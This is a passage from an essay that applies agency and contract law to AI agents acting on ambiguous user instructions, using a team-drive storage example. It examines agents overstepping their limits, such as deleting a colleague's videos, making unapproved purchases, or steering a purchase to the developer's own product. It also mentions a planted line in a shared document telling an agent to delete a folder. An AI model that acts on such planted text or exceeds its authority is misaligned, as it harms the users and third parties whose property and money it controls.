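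The Lords held that he had to accept the sugar because his letter could also mean that the firm might send the order in more than one shipment, and the firm had acted on that reading in good faith. Lord Chelmsford thought that a principal who gives an order with two equally possible meanings cannot disown the agent for choosing the unintended one, because the principal should have written more clearly.

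The rule's burden on principals is easier to justify when one considers who else might bear the loss. Dalley, in *A Theory of Agency Law*, argues that a principal who chooses to act through an agent and receives the benefits should also bear the consequences she could reasonably foresee. Dalley likens agency to a technology that lets a person do more than she could alone, and thinks the law should prevent that technology from shifting costs to other people. Misunderstanding is a foreseeable consequence of giving orders by letter. For an AI agent, this reasoning supports a tolerant standard for judging honest mistakes. If a user's words had two sensible meanings, an evaluator should not count the agent's choice of the unintended one as overstepping.

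The protection covers only reasonable readings, so an agent cannot search for a strained meaning that suits it. If only one of two readings fits the principal's known purpose, the order is not truly ambiguous.

Judges of the High Court of Australia applied the rule in *International Paper Co. v. Spicer* (1906), where the agents' terms of appointment had an unclear clause about the principals' approval. The judges thought the terms could reasonably mean that the agents might make provisional contracts, which would bind the principals unless they objected. If the principals did not object within a reasonable time, a jury could infer that they agreed. An AI agent could often work like this too. It might move files to a holding folder, tell the user, and delete them later if she does not object. This is of little use for steps that the agent cannot take provisionally.

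### When the agent should ask first

In the 1860s a letter from Mauritius to Liverpool took weeks, so the Mauritius firm could not easily ask Livingston what he meant. In *European Asian Bank A.G. v. Punjab and Sind Bank* (1983), Lord Justice Robert Goff of the Court of Appeal adjusted the rule to account for faster communications. The dispute concerned a letter of credit for a cargo of cloves reportedly lost at sea. A letter of credit is a bank's promise to pay a seller who presents the right documents.

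Goff accepted that agents can usually expect to act on their instructions as they stand. But anyone who relies on their own reading of an unclear document must do so reasonably. If the ambiguity is obvious from the document itself and there is time, the agent may well have to ask the principal before acting. Modern communications make it more reasonable to expect this.

An AI agent can usually message its user in seconds to ask what she meant. If she is available to answer and the instruction plainly has two meanings, *Ireland v Livingston* gives the agent little protection if it guesses.

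Taken too far, however, this would have the agent ask about every instruction. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026), a law review article on AI agents and agency law, notes that clarification burdens the principal and can undermine the point of delegating. Goff's qualification concerns ambiguity that is apparent to the agent, and a sensible extension is to ask only when the possible meanings lead to results that differ in ways the user would care about. The agent would then ask whether to delete files or buy storage, but not which of two flights to book when they leave at nearly the same hour.

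The UK Supreme Court considered the opposite situation, a clear instruction that was a terrible idea, in *Philipp v Barclays Bank UK PLC* (2023). According to the court's summary, criminals deceived Fiona Philipp and her husband in 2018 into having Barclays send £700,000, in two payments, from her account to accounts in the United Arab Emirates, and the money was lost. She argued that the bank should not have carried out her instructions because it had reason to suspect fraud.

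The court unanimously rejected that argument. Lord Leggatt held that a bank must promptly make the payments its customer has authorised, and that the "wisdom or risks" of the customer's decisions are not the bank's concern, in a passage quoted in the law firm Wedlake Bell's *Quincecare duty redefined*. A bank's duty to use care and skill arises only if an instruction is unclear or leaves it a choice about how to proceed, according to Guildhall Chambers' *Philipp v Barclays Bank plc [2023] UKSC 25* (2023). The court did allow a trial of the separate claim that Barclays should have taken reasonable steps to recover the money afterwards.

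Earlier cases had required banks to make inquiries before some payments, and Lord Leggatt explained them as ordinary agency law. In those cases, someone acting for the customer, such as a company director, ordered the payment, and the bank had reasonable grounds to believe that this person was defrauding the customer. The bank then has to check, because it is unclear whether the customer authorised the payment. Mrs Philipp gave the order herself, so there was no such doubt about her authorisation.

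The distinction applies quite well to AI agents. A user's clear instruction about her own affairs generally settles the matter, and an agent that repeatedly questions her judgement is exceeding its role. The agent has more reason to doubt an instruction that reaches it through someone else. If it opens a document on the team drive and finds a line telling it to delete the whole folder, it should doubt that the user sent that order, however clear the wording.

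The bank's strict duty is a poorer guide to how much an AI agent should say, because Barclays was processing payments for a customer who had decided what she wanted. A personal assistant who noticed that her employer was about to send his savings to a stranger would mention it, and Lord Leggatt's reasoning would not prevent an AI agent from doing the same before it complied. The case also gives no guidance on a clear order to harm somebody else, since Mrs Philipp's instruction concerned her own money.

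### Is implied authority the legal form of value alignment?

In *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai (2025) connect this body of law with AI research. They observe that both fields struggle with incomplete instructions, which they call under-specification. The law addresses this problem through implied authority. Computer scientists address it through value alignment, the idea that an AI system should act consistently with human values even where its stated objective would allow it to do otherwise.

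Riedl and Desai's main example is an agent that has to send a document by overnight mail. The principal has not named a carrier, so the agent may choose one. Suppose she sets a spending limit of 100 dollars and a delivery deadline of 10 a.m. UPS charges 95 dollars and the US Postal Service 75, but the agent chooses UPS because of recent problems with the mail. They think this would probably be reasonable and authorised, although it costs the principal 20 dollars more. If the agent instead spends 150 dollars, and that exceeds its authority, it owes her the extra 50.

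The choice of UPS shows that implied authority lets the agent spend more than the minimum, within the principal's limit, to make the document more likely to arrive, because its arrival is what she cares about. However, the example is easier than most real instructions, because the principal has set both a budget and a deadline and left only the carrier open.

Riedl and Desai's grocery example is harder. An agent told to buy food might reasonably infer that it should do so "at the best cost", but just after a bird flu outbreak it would have to decide whether a staple such as eggs is still worth buying at a much higher price. They also cite a real case in which a shopping bot bought a dozen eggs for $31.43, including taxes and fees. That is far more than most people would expect to pay, though nothing about the purchase was dangerous or offensive.

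The parallel is weaker here. Riedl and Desai report that AI companies largely agree that an aligned system should be helpful, honest and harmless. Those criteria describe good conduct towards people in general, whereas implied authority depends on what one principal conveyed. The bot that bought the expensive eggs could meet all three criteria and still have exceeded its instructions. So could the AI agent that archived and deleted emails when asked for suggestions, since it was trying to help and did no serious damage.

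Riedl and Desai are fairly optimistic about accidents. They argue that alignment training makes models better at inferring the unstated parts of a request, so an AI agent with an innocent task is increasingly unlikely to carry out a plan that overtly harms someone. They accept that an agent that doesn't understand the consequences of its actions may still exceed its implied authority. Their paper offers an argument and examples but no experiment, and a better guess about a user's wishes is not the same as her permission. The law also gives a human agent a reason to be careful, the 50 dollars, that software does not have. This difference matters to whether agency law can apply to AI agents at all.

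Implied authority is perhaps best understood as one answer to what alignment should aim for when an AI system acts for somebody. It is a more specific design target than harmlessness, and evaluators can check whether an agent met it by looking at the messages, files and permissions the agent had.

### Discretion in Kolt's account

Kolt describes authority in a similar way but pays more attention to how it changes during a task. He starts from legal scholar Tamar Frankel's remark that a person with delegated power is able to use it for more purposes than he is allowed to. Likewise, an AI agent's permissions can let it do more than its instructions authorize. Kolt's main example is Suleyman's retail challenge, which an AI agent, like a human, could attempt only by using discretion.

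More detailed instructions would help only up to a point. Kolt cites the Institute's comment that an agent must still decide what to do when it acts, even if the principal has described its authority in detail and her words are not in real doubt. Following DeMott, he also notes that a principal may leave an instruction open on purpose because she expects the agent to be better placed to decide when the time comes. Kolt therefore sees authority as an ongoing process of interpretation and interaction, in which the principal's answers to questions matter as much as her first instruction.

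Kolt suggests two ways of building this into AI agents: subjecting their discretion to a general duty of loyalty, and training them to be "humble", meaning uncertain about what their principals want, because an uncertain agent is more likely to ask. Simple rules such as obeying the law are useful but will probably not be enough. Kolt does not test these proposals. Humility also has to be calibrated, since an agent that doubts everything would use up the time the user hoped to save.

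An agent's discretion over how to do a task does not automatically include permission to delegate it. Under the American rules that Kolt describes, an agent may appoint a subagent if it reasonably believes that the principal consents, or in an emergency when it cannot reach her and must protect her interests. AI agents already create other AI agents to do parts of their work. If the user knows that her agent works this way, its use of a subagent to search a drive for duplicate files is unlikely to be a problem. Hiring a human contractor with her money would require much clearer evidence that she consents.

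### Applying the test to the team drive

The agent may delete the build files, as it could under the necessity test. The results are different for the two remaining options for the last 10 GB.

Deleting the archive would achieve the user's objective and her words do not exclude it, but an agent's interpretation must be reasonable in context, and the agent knows that the videos are a colleague's. If they are his own property, deleting them without permission could be a tort, which a reasonable agent assumes the principal did not authorise. If they belong to the company, the user may have no right to have them deleted, and she cannot give an agent a right she does not have. This is true even if the agent has full access to the drive. The rule for ambiguous orders does not justify the deletion either, because "free up 50 GB" leaves open which files to delete but cannot reasonably be read to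 include files regardless of who owns them.

This applies more strongly to an agent because it may have notice of more facts. It can open far more files than a person would, so it may read a text file that describes the archive as the only copy. A human assistant who had not opened the folder might have an excuse. Kolt points out that it is hard to establish what an AI agent "knows" or "should know", but here an evaluator can at least check the record to see which files the agent read.

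The purchase is closer to the driver's gasoline. The user mentioned Friday's release, so her objective is evidently to have enough room by then, and the storage costs only 20 dollars a month and can be canceled. Someone also gave the agent access to an account for buying storage. Under the Institute's comments, an agent has to interpret the situation the principal has placed it in as well as her words. If the user connected that account herself, that is some evidence that she expects the agent to buy storage when it needs to. The evidence is weaker if an administrator connected it for every agent in the company.

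On the other hand, she asked for space on the drive to be freed, a subscription continues after Friday, and she set no budget. The agent can therefore see real doubt about whether it may buy storage. If she is at her desk, it should delete the build files, tell her that they came to 40 GB, and ask whether to buy the remaining 10 GB. If nobody can reach her, it can reasonably argue that the purchase is incidental to her objective, even without the separate doctrine for acting when the principal cannot be consulted. It should then choose the smallest monthly plan that covers 10 GB and report the cost immediately.

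This result is better than the one strict necessity gives, because the release goes ahead. But implied authority is less predictable. Careful people could disagree about whether the purchase was incidental, while hardly anyone would dispute that it fails a test requiring an obvious term and no alternatives. Small facts would also change the answer. If the user wrote last month that she wanted to approve all spending, the agent must wait, and if she approved the same purchase before the previous release, the doubt largely disappears.

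### Reasonable by the standards of which trade?

Most of the agents in these cases had a recognised occupation. The firm in Mauritius bought goods for overseas merchants, Adam was an auctioneer, and Richards was running a company. A court asking what a reasonable person in their position would have understood can take evidence of how merchants, auctioneers and company directors usually behave. A general-purpose AI agent has no recognised occupation. It may arrange a holiday and then reorganise a company's files, and nobody has established what is usual for such an agent.

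One reply is that section 2.02 gives custom a fairly modest role. What the agent knows about this principal's meaning comes first, and past dealings are often the best evidence of that meaning. Much of the remaining evidence comes from the task. A team drive has folder names, owners, dates and perhaps a written policy, and a release has a schedule. An AI agent that reads them may know more about this workplace than a newly hired assistant with years of experience elsewhere. It also knows a lot about the customs of many trades and can use that knowledge to help interpret instructions, as long as it keeps the trade magazine example in mind.

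This reply works well for established relationships and well-documented tasks, but less well for a first instruction from a new user or for an agent that keeps no memory between conversations. It also overlooks that custom helps the principal predict what her agent will do. Someone who hires an auctioneer knows roughly what auctioneers do, so she knows what she is permitting if she gives him no further instructions. A user of an AI agent often cannot predict what it will treat as normal, and its habits may change when its supplier replaces the underlying model. Her silence is then weaker evidence of consent, even if the agent understands the trade very well.

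Developers could reduce the problem by offering agents for particular jobs, such as bookkeeping or managing a shared drive, and publishing what each will do without asking. That would give the agent something like Lord Denning's usual scope of an office. Until such roles exist, an agent should be more cautious with unfamiliar kinds of acts than with familiar ones. It can choose a seat on a flight without relying on an established custom, because almost any passenger would accept the choice. But before spending money for the first time on a new user's account, it needs some sign that she approves, and it should ask her if she is available.

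## Act as the principal would wish when she cannot be asked: presumed wishes

A user tells her AI agent to book the eight o'clock train to a meeting in Edinburgh and not to book a flight. The railway then announces a strike while she is out of contact. The agent can follow her instructions and let her miss the meeting, or it can book the flight she ruled out. The tests discussed so far don't help much, because a term implied in fact may not contradict an express one, and implied authority covers only what she conveyed. German law has a separate rule for an agent with good reason to think that the principal would change her mind if she knew the facts.

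### Departing from instructions in German law

The German Civil Code treats a mandate as unpaid work for someone else, but section 675 extends most of the mandate rules to people paid to manage another's affairs. Section 665, as translated in LawEuro's *Title 12. Mandate, contract for the management of the affairs of another*, has three steps.

First, the agent may depart from an instruction if it "may assume in the circumstances" that the principal would approve if she knew the facts. The agent must consider what this principal would approve, which may not be what is best for her. If the user ruled out flying because she is afraid of it, the agent cannot assume she would approve of the flight, however important the meeting is. It probably can if she ruled out flying only because she thought the train was cheaper. A careful agent that guesses wrongly has still followed the rule, because the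 rule depends on what the agent was entitled to assume.

Second, if the principal can still give her approval, the agent must tell her before it departs from the instruction and wait for her decision, even if it has good reason to expect that she would approve.

Third, the agent need not wait if "postponement entails danger". Danger presumably includes serious loss to the principal's affairs as well as physical harm, since the section is about carrying out transactions. Afterwards the agent must account for what it did (section 666), and it can recover expenses it was entitled to consider necessary (section 670).

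The Swiss rule is stricter. Under article 397 of *The Code of Obligations* (1911, droit-bilingue.ch), an agent may depart from instructions only as far as circumstances prevent it from getting permission, and only if it may "safely assume" that the principal would have given permission.

### Acting for someone who gave no instructions

Sections 677 to 687, translated in LawEuro's *Title 13. Agency without specific authorisation*, cover people who step in without a mandate. Suppose a neighbour sees water running out of an empty house and calls a plumber. Under section 677, he must handle the matter as the owner's interests require, in view of the owner's "real or presumed will". He must notify the owner as soon as feasible and wait for an answer unless delay is dangerous.

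Under section 683, the neighbour can recover his costs if stepping in matched both the owner's interest and the owner's real or presumed will. An act can meet one condition and not the other. For example, a new kitchen might raise the value of the house, but the neighbour could not install one and charge the owner for it. If he should have realised that the owner would not want his help, he must pay for any resulting damage, even if he was otherwise careful (section 678). But if he was trying to ward off danger to the owner, he is liable only for intentional harm and gross negligence (section 680).

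An AI agent is in the neighbour's position when it comes across an emergency outside its task. While clearing the team drive, for example, it might read that the company's web address expires tonight. Nothing the user said covers this, so a rule for interpreting her instructions wouldn't help much.

### The European draft rules

A group of legal scholars tried to state the common ground of European private law in the Draft Common Frame of Reference, which appeared in an edition by von Bar, Clive and colleagues (2009), *Principles, Definitions and Model Rules of European Private Law*. It is an academic text that no legislature has adopted. Under its rules on mandates (Book IV.D, article 3:201), an agent may act outside its mandate if

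1. it has a reasonable ground for doing so on the principal's behalf;
2. it has no reasonable opportunity to discover her wishes in the particular circumstances; and
3. it does not know, and could not reasonably be expected to know, that the act is against her wishes in those circumstances.

Between agent and principal, such an act then counts as if the mandate had covered it.

The third condition is weaker than its German counterpart. A German agent needs a reason to think the principal would approve, whereas under the draft the agent only needs to have no reason to think she would object. This is too permissive for an AI agent. Most users have never thought about most of the things an agent could do, so their objections would rarely be on record. The requirement of a reasonable ground reduces the risk, but the German test is safer.

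Other articles cover decisions that the principal ought to make during a task. The agent must ask her as soon as it learns something that calls for her decision. If it has to act before it can reach her or before she replies, it may rely on the "expectations, preferences and priorities" she might reasonably be expected to have, given the information it has gathered. The draft also obliges principals to answer, so the agent may do the same if she fails to give a required direction. This last permission suits a client who ignores her broker's letter better than a user who misses an agent's question among many notifications.

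### Shipmasters and agency of necessity

English judges have been much less willing to reimburse uninvited helpers. In the UK Supreme Court's *Petroleo Brasileiro S.A. v E.N.E. Kos 1 Limited* (2012), Lord Sumption contrasted English law with civil law systems that generally let people recover the cost of benefiting others. He quoted Lord Justice Bowen's 1886 remark that liabilities "are not to be forced upon people behind their backs".

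One exception is agency of necessity. Brown (1992), in *Authority and Necessity in the Law of Agency*, traces it partly to a ship's master's power to act in an emergency to save the ship and her cargo. He thinks the rules come from too many sources to be coherent.

The Court of Appeal's decision in *Industrie Chemiche Italia Centrale v Alexandra G Tsavliris Maritime Co* (*The Choko Star*, 1990) shows how narrow the exception is. In May 1986 a ship carrying soya beans and sunflower seeds ran aground in an Argentine river, and her master signed a salvage agreement on behalf of the ship and the cargo. The cargo owners denied that he could commit them to it, and also complained that he had hired European salvors with no men or equipment in Argentina instead of looking for local help.

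Both sides accepted that a master can bind cargo owners to a salvage contract if

1. salvage assistance is necessary;
2. it is not reasonably practicable to communicate with the owners or obtain their instructions;
3. he acts in good faith in the interests of the cargo; and
4. it is reasonable to enter into the particular contract.

The salvors argued that the master had a broader authority to make reasonable contracts, even where he could have asked the cargo owners. The court rejected this. Lord Justice Parker imagined cargo owners who could have named an experienced local salvor at a good price, and he doubted that they would have told an innocent bystander that the master need not consult them. He relied on Lord Kingsdown, who had explained in 1863 that the master may decide because the owners "have no means of expressing their wishes". The master's authority rests on necessity, so it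 ends once the owners can give their own orders.

Lawyers often discuss the House of Lords decision in *China Pacific S.A. v Food Corporation of India (Winson)* (1981) under the same heading. The *Winson* stranded on a reef in the South China Sea in January 1975 with a cargo of wheat for India. Salvors took about 15,000 tonnes to Manila and paid to store it under cover because it would otherwise have spoiled. The wheat's owner knew this, gave no instructions, and later refused to pay $110,982 of the cost.

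The salvors won because they were looking after someone else's goods and had a duty to preserve them, so they could charge the owner what this reasonably cost. Lord Diplock held that they did not need to show that they could not contact the owner. It was enough that the owner knew the situation and gave no instructions. He contrasted this with committing an owner to a contract with a third party, where the stricter conditions of necessity may apply. Lord Sumption later said that the *Winson* "was not a decision about agency of necessity".

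The distinction is awkward for AI agents because the salvors spent their own money and asked for it back. An AI agent has no money of its own, and each purchase it makes on the user's account commits her to a seller. An AI agent that buys something without asking is therefore more like the master signing the salvage agreement than the salvors renting a warehouse.

### Four questions in order

The rules differ in detail, as the table shows, but they deal with similar matters.

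| Rule | Reaching the principal | Harm from delay | Her wishes | Reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German mandate (section 665) | Notify her first and wait | Excuses the agent from waiting | The agent may assume she would approve if she knew the facts | The agent must account for what it did |
| German law without a mandate (sections 677–683) | Notify her as soon as feasible, and wait | Excuses the helper from waiting | The act should fit her interest and her real or presumed will | As under a mandate |
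| European draft (article 3:201) | No reasonable opportunity to learn her wishes | Not a separate condition, but the agent needs a reasonable ground | No sign that she would object | The agent must account for its acts and spending |
| English agency of necessity | Not reasonably practicable to get instructions | The act must be necessary | Not a separate condition; the agent must act in good faith in the owner's interests | Not among the four conditions |

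An AI agent could work through them in this order:

1. Can she be reached in time? If so, ask her and wait for the answer.
2. Would waiting do serious harm? If not, wait, even if she is away for a week.
3. What is known of her wishes? Act only if there is good evidence that she would approve if she knew the facts.
4. What does she need to be told? As soon as possible, report what was done, why, and what it cost, and leave further decisions to her.

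Predicting the principal's wishes comes third because an AI agent that began there could easily justify ignoring the two questions that limit its power. The answers to those questions are also easier to check, because an evaluator can see from the log whether the agent sent a message, how long it waited and when the deadline was.

### The case for a power to depart from the words

This is the only doctrine in the comparison that openly lets an agent depart from what the principal said. People give instructions based on facts that may change, and obeying after the change can defeat the purpose of the instruction. Doing nothing is not always safe either. In *Great Northern Railway v Swaffield* (1874), one of the cases behind the *Winson*, a horse arrived at a station late at night and nobody came for it, so the railway company paid for a stable. The judges allowed the company to recover the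 cost, and one observed that its only other choice was to leave the horse at the station or on the high road.

An agent without such a power has a reason to stretch the meaning of its instructions instead. It could decide that buying storage "frees up" space, or that "don't book a flight" only applied if the trains were running. Such readings are sometimes fair, but an agent that treats every departure as interpretation never has to tell the user that it departed. Under section 665, the agent has to recognise that it is about to depart from her instructions and tell her, so that she can correct it or give a better instruction next time.

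The power is also temporary. The agent can act on presumed wishes here only while the user is out of reach and delay is harmful, so she can end the power by answering. A general rule that an agent should do whatever the user would want would apply even when she could be asked.

### When the release will fail before anyone can reach her

Suppose the user in the team-drive example cannot be reached. The AI agent deletes the 40 GB of build files, as her instruction allows, and is still 10 GB short. If it learned of the shortfall while she was at her desk and said nothing, it should not rely on her absence later. Under the European draft, the duty to ask begins when the agent learns that she has a decision to make.

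Suppose she had already left. The agent should still message her, and since buying storage takes only minutes, it can wait most of Thursday for a reply. It should also ask the colleague, who might solve the problem by moving his own videos. If neither has replied when the purchase can no longer wait, the first two questions are settled, because she cannot be reached and further delay would ruin the release.

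There is strong evidence that she would approve of the purchase, since a failed release would almost certainly cost her more than 20 dollars. The agent may therefore buy the smallest sufficient plan, and it should report why the purchase could not wait and how to cancel. The emergency ends with the release, so she should then decide whether to keep the plan.

The case for the purchase does not depend on whether "free up" can mean "buy". The purchase might be justified even if she had earlier written that she wants to approve all spending, a message that would rule it out under implied authority. Such a rule is usually meant for ordinary days, and the agent could have grounds to think she would make an exception for 20 dollars. But the message is also evidence that she cares about control, and her employer may have imposed the rule, so the agent would need some sign that she treats it as flexible.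 If she had written "spend nothing, even if the release slips", she would already have decided this case, and the agent would have to let the release fail.

Deleting the archive fails on the third question. The agent has little reason to think the user would approve of destroying a colleague's videos to save 20 dollars. Even if she would, her presumed wishes cannot substitute for his, and he presumably wants to keep the videos.

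None of these rules lists reversibility as a condition, but it matters. Suppose the agent is 90 per cent sure of the user's approval in each case. If it is wrong, the purchase costs her up to 20 dollars, but the deletion may destroy someone's irreplaceable videos. A reversible step also leaves her a choice when she returns. The agent must still ask a user who is available, even if the step is reversible. In *The Choko Star*, Lord Justice Parker accepted that saving cargo differs from selling it or throwing it overboard, but still held that the master must consult the owners if he can.

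If there were no storage account, the agent should look for another way to preserve the files. During the Franco-Prussian War, the master of the *Argos* brought petroleum to Le Havre and found the port full of munitions and closed to flammable cargo. He carried it back to London, and the Privy Council held that the shippers had to pay for the return voyage. The agent's equivalent would be to move the archive, intact, to another company drive it is allowed to use and tell both people where it is. If there were no such drive, the release would have to fail.

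Even the purchase might not meet the English conditions, because the cases concern goods at risk rather than a missed release date. Vollans, in *Global Technology and Modern Commercial Agency of Necessity*, argues that this narrow idea of necessity, more than modern communication, is the main obstacle to wider use of the doctrine. He adds that the seller cannot check whether the agent could have obtained instructions. The German rule is a better model for an AI agent because it was written for people carrying out any kind of task.

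### Hypothetical consent is not consent

In 1973 the philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected to arguments from what people would have agreed to. He was criticising John Rawls, who had defended principles of justice as the ones people would choose without knowing their own place in society. Dworkin wrote that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". He imagined owning a painting that he would have sold for 100 dollars on Monday, before he discovered that it was valuable. He argued that it would be unfair to make him sell it at that price on Wednesday merely because he would have agreed on Monday.

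The user who returns to find a 20-dollar charge has not agreed to it either. If the fact that she would have said yes counted as agreement, an AI agent that predicted her well enough would never need to ask her anything, and she would have less say over her own affairs as its predictions improved.

The best reply concedes that presumed wishes are not consent. They guide someone who has to choose while the person entitled to choose cannot. Each of these rules gives way when the principal can speak for herself, as Dworkin could on Wednesday. Similarly, under the European draft, a doctor may treat a patient who cannot consent if the treatment must be provided in an emergency, but must consider, as far as possible, any opinion the patient expressed earlier (von Bar and colleagues, chapter on treatment). The unconscious patient has not agreed, but the doctor considers what the patient would want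 because the alternative is to act on the doctor's own preferences.

This reply justifies acting more easily than it justifies charging her. Bowen's worry about liabilities forced on people behind their backs applies to an agent that pays from the user's account, because the money is gone before she can object. Her later approval may settle the matter between them, but the agent cannot count on it when it acts, and people often misjudge what even their close relatives would want. Developers could reduce the problem by telling users in advance what the agent will do in an emergency and letting them set a spending limit or turn off its authority to act in one. A user who had set a limit of 50 dollars for such cases would have actually consented to the storage plan, and the agent would have to guess only whether this was the kind of emergency she had in mind.

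## Do not exploit the silence: good faith and loyalty

The doctrines discussed so far suit an agent that is honestly trying to work out what its instructions require, but they are less useful against one that takes advantage of what the instructions leave out. Suppose the AI agent on the team drive could buy the extra storage from either of two suppliers, one of which belongs to the company that developed the agent. The user named no supplier, so either purchase fits her instructions. If the agent picks the developer's product because the developer earns money from it, it has exploited her silence, even if she would have been content with that product.

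The law addresses this problem through two duties. Good faith applies between the parties to a contract, who may look after their own interests but may not use a gap in the contract to defeat what the other side bargained for. Loyalty is stricter and applies to agents.

### A letter that left something out

Section 205 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Contracts (Second)* (1981) gives each party to a contract a duty of good faith and fair dealing in performing and enforcing it. This duty is too general to settle many disputes, so judges have had to work out what it forbids. Judge Richard Posner did this in *Market Street Associates Limited Partnership v. Frey* (1991), a case about a shopping centre in Milwaukee.

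The retailer J.C. Penney had sold the centre to General Electric's pension trust and leased it back for 25 years. Paragraph 34 of the lease let the tenant ask the trust to finance improvements costing at least 250,000 dollars. If financing negotiations failed, the tenant could buy the property back for roughly the original price plus 6 per cent a year, which might be well below its market value.

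Penney later transferred the lease to a partnership called Market Street Associates. In 1988 its general partner, Orenstein, tried to buy the centre, but the trust wanted 3 million dollars. He then wrote to ask for 2 million dollars for improvements, without mentioning the lease. A second letter mentioned the lease but not paragraph 34. The trust refused his first request because it had no interest in loans under 7 million. Orenstein replied that he was disappointed and would look elsewhere. About a month later he announced that he was buying the centre under paragraph 34, apparently for only 1 million dollars.

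Nothing in the lease obliged the tenant to mention paragraph 34. Posner accepted that people may profit from knowing more than the other side. A buyer may pay less than she knows a property is worth, since otherwise she could not recover the cost of finding out. Nor does a party have to relax the terms when the other gets into difficulty. But he thought it was different to deliberately exploit a partner's oversight about his rights under a contract they had already signed. He called this "sharp dealing" and compared it to theft, because both produce nothing of value and make people spend money on protection, such as locks or longer contracts.

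A user who expected her AI agent to exploit every omission would likewise have to try to write complete instructions, which nobody can do.

Posner placed good faith halfway between a fiduciary's duty and the duty not to commit fraud. Whether Orenstein had acted in good faith depended on his state of mind. If he believed the trust knew about paragraph 34 or would surely look it up, his silence was not dishonest, but if he hoped nobody would check, he was trying to trick the trust. The lower court had ruled for the trust without a trial, so Posner's court sent the case back. The lower court ruled for the trust again, according to the Seventh Circuit's opinion on the next appeal, *21 F.3d 782*.

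Posner described good faith as an attempt to approximate the terms the parties would have negotiated if they had foreseen the dispute. He denied that judges were trying to improve the morals of business people. One of his examples is a contract in which a buyer may order as much of a product as it requires at a fixed price. If the market price rises, the buyer may not inflate its "requirements" to resell the surplus at a profit. The contract's wording allows this, but the parties would have excluded it if they had thought of it. A literal-minded AI agent goes wrong in a similar way, although the buyer does so knowingly.

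### Honesty in Canada and England

The Supreme Court of Canada took a narrower and firmer line in *Bhasin v. Hrynew* (2014). Bhasin sold education savings plans for Can-Am under a contract that renewed automatically every three years unless one side gave six months' notice. Hrynew, a competitor, wanted Bhasin's business and pressed Can-Am to merge the two agencies. Can-Am told the securities regulator, but not Bhasin, about a plan for Bhasin to work for Hrynew. When Bhasin asked whether the merger was settled, Can-Am answered equivocally. It also appointed Hrynew to audit its dealers and misled Bhasin about Hrynew's duty to keep his records confidential. Can-Am then gave notice that it would not renew the contract, and most of Bhasin's sales agents went to Hrynew.

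Can-Am had an express right not to renew, but Justice Cromwell, writing for a unanimous court, found a breach because every contract carries a duty of honest performance. The parties must not lie or knowingly mislead each other about matters directly linked to performing the contract. He added that the duty does not require them to disclose information or put the other side first. Bhasin recovered 87,000 dollars, the value of his business. Swan (2014) points out in *Supreme Court of Canada Recognizes a New Common Law Duty* that the parties may adjust the scope of the duty but cannot exclude it altogether.

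English judges have been more reluctant. Bingham explained in a 1987 case about photographic transparencies that English law had no overriding principle of good faith and had developed piecemeal answers to particular kinds of unfairness. The best-known challenge to that tradition is *Yam Seng Pte Ltd v International Trade Corporation Ltd* (2013), a High Court case about the right to distribute Manchester United fragrances. Mr Justice Leggatt, who later decided the *Philipp* case as Lord Leggatt, thought the traditional hostility to good faith was misplaced. He doubted that English law was ready to imply good faith into every commercial contract by default, but saw no difficulty in implying it in fact, from what the parties must have taken for granted. The Court of Appeal said the same year that English law still had no general doctrine of good faith.

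On Leggatt's approach, good faith must pass the officious bystander test, and its core, honesty, passes easily. Two parties asked whether they may lie to each other about performance would quickly say no. An AI agent can therefore treat honesty towards its user as settled, even when other parts of its instructions are uncertain.

### An earnout and a closed route in Delaware

Delaware judges, who decide many disputes over the sale of American companies, call the same duty the implied covenant of good faith and fair dealing. They apply it when one party abuses its discretion in a way that defeats the deal's purpose, and when something happens that the contract did not anticipate. In both situations, they ask what reasonable parties would have agreed to when they signed. The Delaware Supreme Court considered the limits of this covenant in *Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis Advisors LLC* (2026).

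In 2019 Johnson & Johnson bought Auris Health, a maker of surgical robots, for 3.4 billion dollars. It agreed to pay Auris's shareholders up to 2.35 billion more, known as an earnout, if the robots reached ten milestones. Eight milestones required clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. A novel device with no suitable predecessor may need De Novo review, which usually takes longer. Johnson & Johnson promised "commercially reasonable efforts" to reach these milestones, meaning the efforts it normally made for its own priority devices.

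After the sale, the FDA told the companies that first-generation surgical robots like Auris's iPlatform could no longer use the 510(k) route. Johnson & Johnson wrote the value of the milestones down to zero, recorded a gain of about $984 million, and later shelved iPlatform. It paid none of the earnout, and Fortis sued on behalf of the former shareholders.

The trial judge found a gap because both sides had assumed when they signed that the 510(k) route would be available, and the agreement did not deal with its closure. She found that the De Novo route was only a little more burdensome, and held that the implied covenant required Johnson & Johnson to seek De Novo clearance and count it as reaching the first iPlatform milestone.

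The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Justice LeGrow held that the agreement left no gap to fill, because it repeatedly tied the payments to 510(k) and put the risk of FDA "developments" on the shareholders. The FDA had also announced plans to change the 510(k) programme about three months before the parties signed, so they could have bargained over that possibility. LeGrow explained that the covenant covers events nobody could have anticipated, "not developments that the parties simply failed to consider". The ruling cut about 300 million dollars from the award, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel.

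Johnson & Johnson still lost most of the appeal, on other grounds. It had broken its express promise of reasonable efforts, for instance by making iPlatform compete against one of its own robots and then merging the two projects. It had also committed fraud by describing a $100 million milestone as almost certain when it knew that a patient had died in a related study and that the FDA was investigating. The sellers' protection came mainly from an express clause they had negotiated and from the ordinary law of fraud. The covenant remains useful against deliberate sabotage. Potter Anderson's *Recent Earnout Decisions by Delaware Courts Provide Implied Covenant Lessons* describes two lower-court rulings that allowed claims to proceed where buyers had apparently harmed their own business to avoid paying an earnout, for example by not collecting customers' payments.

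The Delaware rule is almost the reverse of the Singapore court's first step for implied terms. In Singapore a judge may fill a gap only if it was an oversight, while in Delaware an oversight is not enough if the parties could have foreseen the event. The Delaware rule makes sense for a merger agreement between companies with teams of lawyers, but it would be a poor rule for instructions that a user gives an AI agent without a lawyer's help. The user could have foreseen almost anything missing from a one-line request, and she left it out because writing everything down would take longer than doing the task.

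The judgment applies better to AI agents where a user sets a condition, as in *Barton v Morris*. If the user writes "publish once the security team approves", an agent must not substitute another team's approval, even if the security team's approval has become impossible to get.

### What an agent owes beyond good faith

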